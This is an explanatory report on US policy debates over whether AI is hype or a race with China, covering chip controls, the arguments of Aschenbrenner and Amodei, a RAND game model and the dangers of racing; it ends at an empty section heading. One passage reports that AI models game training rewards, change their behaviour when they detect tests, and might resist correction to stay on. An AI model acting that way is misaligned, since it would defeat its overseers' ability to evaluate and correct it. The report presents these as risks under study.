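# AI as hype or as a race with China: how Washington's policy elites see it and what changes their view

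## Background: who makes AI policy in Washington and how talk of a race began

American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) includes decisions about which chips companies may sell abroad, what the Pentagon buys, and whether developers must test a model before they release it. Officials and their advisers disagree about how powerful AI will be within a few years and whether the United States must beat China to it, and these disagreements affect many of the decisions. Talk of a race between the two countries took hold in Washington after 2017, when the Chinese government published a national plan for AI, and it has continued through two changes of president.

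### The people who decide

Policy elites are the officials, legislators, senior staff, advisers, think-tank experts and lobbyists who make or directly influence US policy. On AI, the most powerful work in or near the White House, where responsibility shifted several times in 2026. For eight months Susie Wiles, as President Donald Trump's chief of staff, coordinated the departments and agencies that deal with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. On November 6 Trump announced that she would move to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*).

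A month earlier Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at the head of a new AI task force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief places AI among matters of national security, although the trade commission chairman and the personnel head bring in consumer protection and the federal workforce. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the group as relying on current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

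Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has long been central to the Trump administration's work on AI, and in September 2026 he was mentioned for the post of White House "AI czar", according to Gold and Talcott (2026), *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’*. The investor David Sacks held that title earlier in Trump's second term.

The Commerce Department has the most direct influence on China through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces export controls. These are legal limits on selling goods abroad, and here they mainly cover advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon matters as a customer. Its AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race idea.

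Congress passes laws, approves spending and sets up commissions. Since January 2023 the House has had a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the China committee. It investigates, holds hearings and publishes recommendations, but it cannot advance a bill.

Think tanks supply analysis and staff. Several people who worked on the 2022 chip controls had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. The publication Transformer names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and the research organization RAND. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. Companies lobby, and their executives sit on official commissions and take government jobs.

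### What the main terms mean

Framing is presenting an issue so that one feature decides how people judge it. For example, a bill might require companies to test their AI models before release. A senator who accepts the race framing, which treats AI as a contest with China that the United States must win, will want to know whether testing would slow American companies down. A colleague who accepts the hype claim, that people exaggerate AI's present or near-future abilities, returns or strategic importance, may doubt that the bill is needed.

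Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, define it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe it as systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. A model that reasons well about many subjects could meet the 2018 definition but not the 2025 one, because doing a job takes more than answering the questions that come up in it. Two officials who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore be using different definitions.

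Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Amadori and colleagues use the term for a range of systems, from AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds in every domain to AI that surpasses all of humanity combined.

The word "superintelligence" has become harder to interpret since September 2026, when Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found some agencies still using the old term in December. In November, when a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether an AI error might explain a nationwide halt to flights, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). An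 official who now talks of superintelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot, so the word alone is poor evidence that its user holds short timelines, the belief that AGI will arrive within a few years.

Researchers themselves were far apart on timing before the subject reached most politicians. Everitt and colleagues collected three surveys:

- 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median date of 2045 for superhuman AGI.
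- A larger survey of 550 people produced medians between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group.
- 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 gave a median of 2061, though for a slightly different event: AI outdoing human workers at every task.

Individual answers ranged from a few years to never. In the survey of conference presenters, Asian respondents expected the event more than 30 years sooner than North Americans did. All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are of little use for predicting timing now, but they show that an official looking for an expert consensus in 2018 would not have found one.

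A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public, so anyone can download and run it. Open weights matter for trade policy because a government can refuse to license a chip shipment but has no practical way to recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, a military or the world. A country can lead in building frontier models but lag in diffusion if its hospitals, factories and ministries are slow to use them.

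### Two questions and four positions

How capable AI will soon be is a separate question from whether the United States must beat China, since the first is about technology and the second is about strategy. Someone can doubt that AGI is near and still want American companies to outsell Chinese ones everywhere, while a person who expects superintelligence within five years can conclude that neither country should want a race toward it. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four positions.

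| Position | Very powerful AI soon? | Must the US beat China? | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to AGI | Yes | Yes | The United States builds AGI or superintelligence first |
| Race for market share | No, or it matters less than sales | Yes | The world uses American chips, models and standards |
| Powerful AI but restraint | Yes | No | Governments keep the technology under control, perhaps by slowing down together |
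| Neither powerful soon nor a race | No | No | AI gets the same treatment as other useful and flawed technologies |

The table helps sort arguments but is a poor way to sort people, who change their views and sometimes fit in two cells at once.

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, come closest to the market-share position. Krishnan has dismissed the belief that AGI is close as a harmful distraction that has been "effectively proven wrong", and Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Transformer, which quotes both, argues that if AGI is not the finish line, the case for cutting off China's supply of chips is weaker and the case for selling American technology widely is stronger. The later disputes over chips are largely about this point.

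Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion differently, into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over rivals, and this view corresponds to the race to AGI. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace of progress but expect humanity to lose control of the result, which is a reason for restraint. So the people in the table's two "yes, soon" rows may agree about timing, and perhaps about Beijing's intentions too, but they disagree about whether whoever builds superintelligence could control it. The third doctrine, replacement, holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order. It does not fit neatly into one cell, since a person who believes it may or may not want to compete with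 China.

Alexandr Wang is one person whose public message about AI has changed. In January 2025, as chief executive of the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". By late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and Giella reported his warning that superintelligence was coming soon and that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI. He doubted that people could keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint. Wang may still want the United States to beat China, but he now also fears losing control of AI, and the two concerns can lead to different policies.

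### China's plan of 2017 and the American reaction

On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of building a first-mover advantage. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, made the text available in English within two weeks. The plan has three stages:

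- By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan.
- By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. The target for the core industry rose to more than 400 billion yuan.
- By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion.

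An American official could find cause for alarm in the document, which tied AI to national defense and called for technology to pass in both directions between civilian and military users. But it also contained a good deal of ordinary industrial policy, including financial targets, technical standards, and plans for medicine, manufacturing and care of an aging population. It called for companies to take the lead in choosing technologies. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips and had far too few top researchers.

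The Chinese state did not start the country's AI boom. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described a country already full of AI conferences, self-driving car projects and chatbot start-ups. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Triolo and Goodrich wrote that the big Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only just "lurching into motion" behind them.

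People in Washington paid more attention to China's ambition than to the admitted gaps. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compared the contest to the space race and said it might matter more. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restrictions on American companies could make them fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

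By then the idea had reached electoral politics. At the first Democratic presidential debate of 2019, Pete Buttigieg, then a mayor, warned that China could soon "run circles around us in artificial intelligence". The Intercept, a news site, objected that summer that nobody pressing for a race had defined victory or explained which problems more AI would solve. It also pointed out that some of China's most visible AI spending went on surveillance, where coming second might be acceptable. The complaint that nobody had defined victory was fair in 2019. Later advocates of the race did define it, but they disagreed on the definition.

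### The commission of 2021

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The 15 members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so several of the companies that stood to sell AI to the government helped write the advice. The commissioners approved their final report unanimously and delivered it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

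Their warning was blunt. In NSCAI's *Final Report* they wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The government, in their view, was not organizing or investing to win. They asked for a great deal:

- Non-defense spending on AI research should double every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.
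- The armed forces should be ready for AI-enabled warfare by 2025.
- The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips, and make more of them at home.
- Washington and its allies should coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment.
- A new council under the vice president should run technology strategy from the White House.
- Immigration rules should let in and keep more skilled researchers.

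The commissioners called a $40 billion investment a "modest down payment", as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted, and foresaw federal spending in the hundreds of billions.

Alongside competition, they proposed talks with rivals about how AI might destabilize a crisis. They also proposed a public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and hoped Russia and China would match it. They opposed seeking a global ban on autonomous weapons.

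The commissioners' idea of the race was also broader than the one that followed. "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon," they wrote, and they compared AI to electricity, which Thomas Edison had called a "field of fields". They believed that early leaders gain an advantage that builds on itself. But the executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and most of what they wanted would make sense to someone who expected steady progress in useful software. In the table's terms, the commission was firm about China and mostly set aside the question of AGI.

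### The chip controls of October 2022

For decades, American export policy had aimed to keep rivals somewhat behind. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that aim in a speech on September 16, 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan 2022). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Eighteen months earlier, the NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations.

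AI was not yet the center of the strategy. Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, and AI was one item under computing.

The controls followed on October 7, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It required licenses for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and for equipment bound for Chinese factories that made advanced chips. These chips included logic chips, which do the calculating, with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, and two kinds of memory chips that met separate thresholds. The bureau would apply a "presumption of denial" to Chinese-owned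 factories and decide case by case on those owned by multinational companies. Americans also needed a license to support advanced chip production at certain Chinese factories. The last of the rules took effect on October 21.

The bureau also extended its authority over some goods that foreign companies made outside the United States. This gave the policy much of its force, because a purely domestic rule would have let Chinese buyers buy from suppliers in other countries. According to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls*, practically every high-end chip in the world has some connection to American technology, and China had no equal substitutes of its own.

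Analysts immediately recognized the measures as a break with past policy. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades and judged that they were meant to slow China's development dramatically, if not freeze it. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, likewise described the rules as designed to freeze advanced chip production and supercomputing in China. It also stressed that the United States had imposed them unilaterally. The bureau's officials said they had consulted close allies, but the United States could do that and still act alone.

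AGI's role in the decision is hard to establish. Transformer attributes Biden's policy of containment partly to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance, and Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. In public, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave more conventional reasons: weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. One official cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, echoing the 2017 plan. The announcement does not mention AGI. Some of the policy's architects may well have had it in mind, but an official who thought AGI was a fantasy could have approved the controls for the stated reasons alone.

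### ChatGPT and the turn toward AGI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than two months after the controls. Until then, most officials had encountered AI as a component of something else, such as a drone or a surveillance camera. Now they could type a question and get a fluent answer. The chips that Commerce had just restricted turned out to be the ones companies needed to build such systems.

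The prospect of AGI began to worry senior people in the Biden administration. Transformer reports that three ideas spread together in policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would hold a decisive strategic advantage. Combined with the existing rivalry with China, these ideas gave the race a definite goal and the chip controls a new purpose, to keep China from reaching AGI first. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, each developed the argument for racing China to advanced AI in a widely read 2024 essay.

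Axios reporters spoke to senior Biden officials in January 2025, as the officials were leaving office, and every background conversation came back to China. The reporters concluded that each move on AI "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Departing officials have reason to make a policy sound more single-minded than it was, and Sullivan's 2022 speech had been much broader, also covering biotechnology and clean energy.

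## The argument for racing China to advanced AI

In their 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner and Amodei came to the race with China from different directions. Aschenbrenner wrote as a strategist who feared a Chinese victory. Amodei wrote mostly about the good that AI could do, and came to China late in his essay. Between them they supplied the five premises of the argument for racing:

1. AGI is near.
2. Progress will speed up sharply once AGI arrives, because AGI can do AI research.
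3. The first country to have it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. China is trying to get there, or soon will.
5. American policy can change who is first.

Anyone who accepts all five, and would rather the United States predominate than China, has a serious reason to want a race. Aschenbrenner also defended the preference for the United States, writing that he did not know which values were right but trusted democracies because they can experiment and correct their errors.

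### How the two essays support the premises

Aschenbrenner (2024) extended past trends in AI to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. The computing power used in training runs was roughly tripling each year, and better algorithms were adding a gain of about the same size. More gains came from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. Together these trends implied that by 2027 there would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The comparison with schoolchildren is loose, because GPT-4 knew far more than any teenager but failed at things most teenagers can do.

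In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he found imprecise. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do by computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

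Both men expected it sooner than most of the field did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates of how long this will take have fallen quickly since.

The two essayists differed on acceleration. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reasoned that AI could speed up its own development without mastering robotics or laboratory biology. It would only have to do the job of an AI researcher, who reads papers, has ideas, tests them on a computer and interprets the results. He estimated that the companies' chips could soon run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, at a time when a leading laboratory employed a few hundred. At half an order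 of magnitude a year, human progress in algorithms comes to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He thought the automated researchers could probably make that much progress in less than a year.

Aschenbrenner took several objections seriously. Experiments need chips, and a million times more researchers would not have a million times more chips. If AI can do only 70% of the work, the people who do the other 30% limit the overall pace. Good ideas also become harder to find. He replied that he was assuming only a tenfold speedup from a millionfold increase in effort, and that the difficult last stage of automation would probably cause a delay of a couple of years. The most compelling counterargument he had heard came from a friend, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. If the reason is that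 they lack chips, adding researchers may help less than he supposed.

Amodei expected a weaker effect. He wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that experiments, data, human institutions and the laws of physics would increasingly limit what extra intelligence could achieve.

Aschenbrenner based the premise about decisive advantage on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on geopolitics, he attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argued that if superintelligent researchers compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a country one to three years ahead could have the same kind of superiority. He believed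 this superiority would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors.

He forecast that the Communist Party would "wake up to AGI" as AI investment and capabilities grew, though he did not claim that China was already racing. He thought China could then compete by building more than the United States and stealing what it lacked. China could already make 7-nanometer chips, which he thought good enough, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the finished model.

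He therefore argued that the government should force the laboratories to protect their secrets, that companies should build their data centers in the United States, and that the laboratories should work with the military. These steps were meant to give the United States a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. It could use part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment.

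Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. He called this his "current guess" and thought even a temporary lead might be enough.

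### What fails without each premise

The premises support different parts of the policy, so an official who rejects one of them need not give up the whole of it.

| If this is false | This no longer follows | A supporter of competition could still argue for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Emergency spending at the expense of other weapons | Patient investment in chips, skilled people and adoption |
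| Progress speeds up sharply | A lead of a few months could settle the contest | Keeping a lead of several years |
| The first to have AGI gains a decisive advantage | Coming second is a disaster that justifies grave risks | Leading for the sake of income and influence |
| China is racing or soon will | Any American pause hands China the victory | Guarding secrets and chips in case Beijing changes course |
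| American policy can change who is first | The race is worth its cost | Preparing to live with a rival's AGI |

Acting on the premise that AGI is imminent has the clearest cost. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) argues that if AGI were imminent, Washington would have to put every other long-term national security investment second, which could mean cutting or even scrapping the next generation of fighter aircraft and attack submarines. If AGI failed to arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China cemented its industrial dominance. Writing in August 2025, Webster thought near-term AGI unlikely and recommended a slower approach that the government could scale up later.

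The most direct challenge is to the claim of a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike has to work the first time, and no one can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. So even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example is not a counterexample, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

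Fearon's argument does not rule out a great deal of harm short of conquest, and he worries that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. His argument also does not settle how governments would behave. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike was technically impossible.

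The premise about American policy is weaker than it looks. By Aschenbrenner's own account, security has to come before speed, because if Chinese agents can copy whatever American laboratories discover, money that speeds up American research speeds up Chinese research too. The government also has limited influence through its own research budget. Webster put federal spending on AI research and development at $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2025, compared with $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Washington has more power over who is first through export controls, electricity permits and security rules.

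### The argument enters government

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted the conclusion in full and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that produced the atomic bomb, so the comparison implied a single goal, a large federal role and a need to get there before a rival.

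Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar. In *The Project*, a later chapter, he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to him, accepts that investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that the national security state will take over the research. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The government made commercial deals and loosened export controls, which is not how Aschenbrenner had expected it to respond if it believed him.

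The reasoning had developed more gradually inside the Biden administration. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how officials at first wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, then from about 2021 and 2022 became concerned with China in particular. Policy then aimed both to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down. The departing officials' talks with Axios in January 2025 reflected the same concern.

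The idea that delay is the greater danger survived the change of president. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon's leadership judged that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, in which an AI system might pursue goals people didn't intend. An officer could agree without expecting AGI, since a military that adopts useful software late may lose to one that adopts it early. Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, doesn't commit him to a view about AGI either. Officials often accept the conclusion without accepting all five premises, which makes it hard to know what evidence would change their minds.

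### The choices and payoffs in RAND's model

Many people who expect powerful AI soon still reject the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the choice of whether to race as a game, which helps show where these people disagree with the race's supporters.

In a model of the race, two countries each choose a pace without knowing the other's choice. They can keep to a baseline pace, which leaves room for reducing risk, or accelerate, which gives that a lower priority. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs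 fall by *c*, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war between great powers.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, while by matching the rival's caution it would expect ½*A* + ½*B*. The difference is

(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

The first part is the gain from a better chance of winning, and *c* is the added danger. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter (illustrative numbers, not RAND's), the gain is 20. The outcome then depends on whether *c* is more or less than 20.

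| Choices | Payoffs to countries 1 and 2 if *c* = 10 | Payoffs to countries 1 and 2 if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint is worth little because each side gains by breaking it. When the cost is 30, a country that accelerates while the other holds back drops from 60 to 50. This makes it a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable and the countries have to settle on the better outcome together.

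In both columns, though, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate gains 20 by accelerating too. The danger doesn't affect its choice because the rival has already created it. On these assumptions, an official who is certain that China is racing should join the race even if he thinks it extremely dangerous. This is why so much of the argument in Washington is about Beijing's intentions, and why a mistake about them would have serious consequences.

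The result assumes that a second reckless country adds no danger beyond what the first creates, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among those they might change. If a second racer instead added more than 20 to the harm in the example, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival who is racing. Someone whose main fear is losing control of AI could reasonably find this more realistic, since two hurried projects give two chances of disaster.

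Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, because countries revise their plans. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability *p*, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. Let *C* be a country's return when both are cautious, and *F* its return when it accelerates alone. If each side fixes its strategy in advance, caution on both sides is stable when

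((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

When the cost is 10, the bracket also equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution must yield about 1.1 more per round than breaking ranks. If the chance is 50%, it must yield 10 more. Short timelines thus make cooperation harder when racing is already tempting. When the cost is 30, the bracket is negative and shorter timelines make restraint more stable, so they can count for or against racing.

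Countries can also threaten to race in every later round if another country cheats. The threat works only if cheating can be detected. It can then sustain cooperation if ordinary progress under restraint is beneficial enough and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

Abraham and colleagues call the model mathematically neutral. The algebra is neutral, but no one can measure *A*, *B* or *c*, and the model assumes that Washington and Beijing see them the same way. It also leaves out sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, included sabotage and found that it was each side's dominant choice in a single round, even though cooperation produced the most economic growth.

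### Three dangers of racing

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that the United States should avoid provoking a race even if superintelligence is possible. They identified three dangers.

The United States could lose a race to superintelligence. Critics of racing see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, but they think American talk of a race may persuade Beijing to try. If Americans act on the forecast that China will race, they could help make it come true.

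A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, for which the Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. And AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could both enter a crisis believing they were ahead. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that one side would attack simply to stop the other's research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers is an extreme step. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

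Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when governments must guess at each other's abilities. Her argument depends on openness as much as speed. But a government that thinks the winner will dominate the loser has a strong reason to hide its progress, as Aschenbrenner's demand for locked-down laboratories illustrates.

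The third danger is that people lose control of AI. Developers train models by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find other ways to earn the reward. Some also recognize when people are testing them and change their behavior, so good test results are less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues think that a system much more intelligent than its makers might resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays on. A race would leave less time to solve this problem, draw researchers away from it and discourage the two countries from working on it together. Rendall and colleagues regard none of this as certain. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

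Aschenbrenner shares much of this fear. He wrote that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety, and that winning it narrowly might be a "pyrrhic victory". He wanted a long lead so that the United States would have time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed too much, namely that China would stand by while the United States built a weapon that could disarm it, that an American monopoly on superintelligence would be safe from a would-be dictator at home, and that the government would want to use its lead to work on safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

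The last objection is hard to answer because a two-year lead protects no one unless somebody in authority orders a pause, and American companies compete with one another as well as with China. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark had already made a broader complaint about Amodei's entente, calling it contrary to American national security interests, whatever a person's ethics or geopolitics.

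The alternative, an international limit on superintelligence, also has weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues concede that it would require intrusive monitoring, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A limit might therefore delay the problem without solving it.

### Trust and verification

Supporters of the race answer any proposal for mutual restraint by asking how the United States would know that China was complying. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also understand that being months behind might mean being behind for good.

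His reasoning came from the history of arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. An agreement to have none would be far less stable, because a country that secretly built a few would suddenly have a large advantage over the others. Aschenbrenner thought an AI agreement would resemble the second kind, since a secret crash program might produce superintelligence before anyone could respond, a danger he called "breakout". His reply relies heavily on AI progress accelerating sharply. If progress after AGI took many years, a country that cheated would gain less each month, and the other side would have longer to notice.

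Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a separate reason for doubt in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that inspectors can look for, but civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would need access to both a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading governments and companies instead. Its members would make military AI recognizable, perhaps through special hardware or watermarks, and companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. The cartel would make military AI easier to monitor, but it would not stop a country from building AGI in a civilian data center.

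Some cooperation requires hardly any trust. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of a warhead. For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods of aligning AI. This would make each project safer but would not slow any of them down.

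The argument for racing also depends on China trusting an American promise. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States, once it was certain to win, offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference if it accepted rules on safety and nonproliferation. Beijing would have to trust that the United States would keep its word even though it no longer needed China's consent. Amodei's offer to adversaries raises a similar doubt, and by 2026 he was himself calling for a slowdown. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to break such a promise, they have a reason to race hard, or to sabotage the frontrunner, before any deal is offered.

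### Four phases of competition

A single argument for or against racing may not apply throughout the competition. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is coming and divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it.

The premises matter differently in each of these situations. While both countries are still pursuing AGI, the case for racing consists mostly of forecasts, and governments have time to set up talks and ways of monitoring each other. When one country is close to AGI, fear that it will gain a decisive advantage is greatest. Aschenbrenner expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at about this point. If only one country has AGI, much depends on how fast it can put it to use. Once both have it, the race to be first is over, but they would still compete over what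 they do with it and share the danger of losing control of it.

CNAS doubts that the third of these situations would automatically bring victory. A country would have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence by using it for tasks where it was worth the cost, and this might not always work. AGI could also weaken the country that owned it, through loss of control or political upheaval at home. CNAS therefore advises Washington to keep American technology out of Chinese AI development and rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, but also to open diplomatic channels with Beijing and put AGI on the agenda.

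CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the race, because it makes sense only if the country in second place still has time to recover. CNAS also warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI might not arrive at a single observable moment. Officials could then believe that China was about to reach AGI when it was still years away or had already reached it.

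## The arguments that AI, or the race, is overstated

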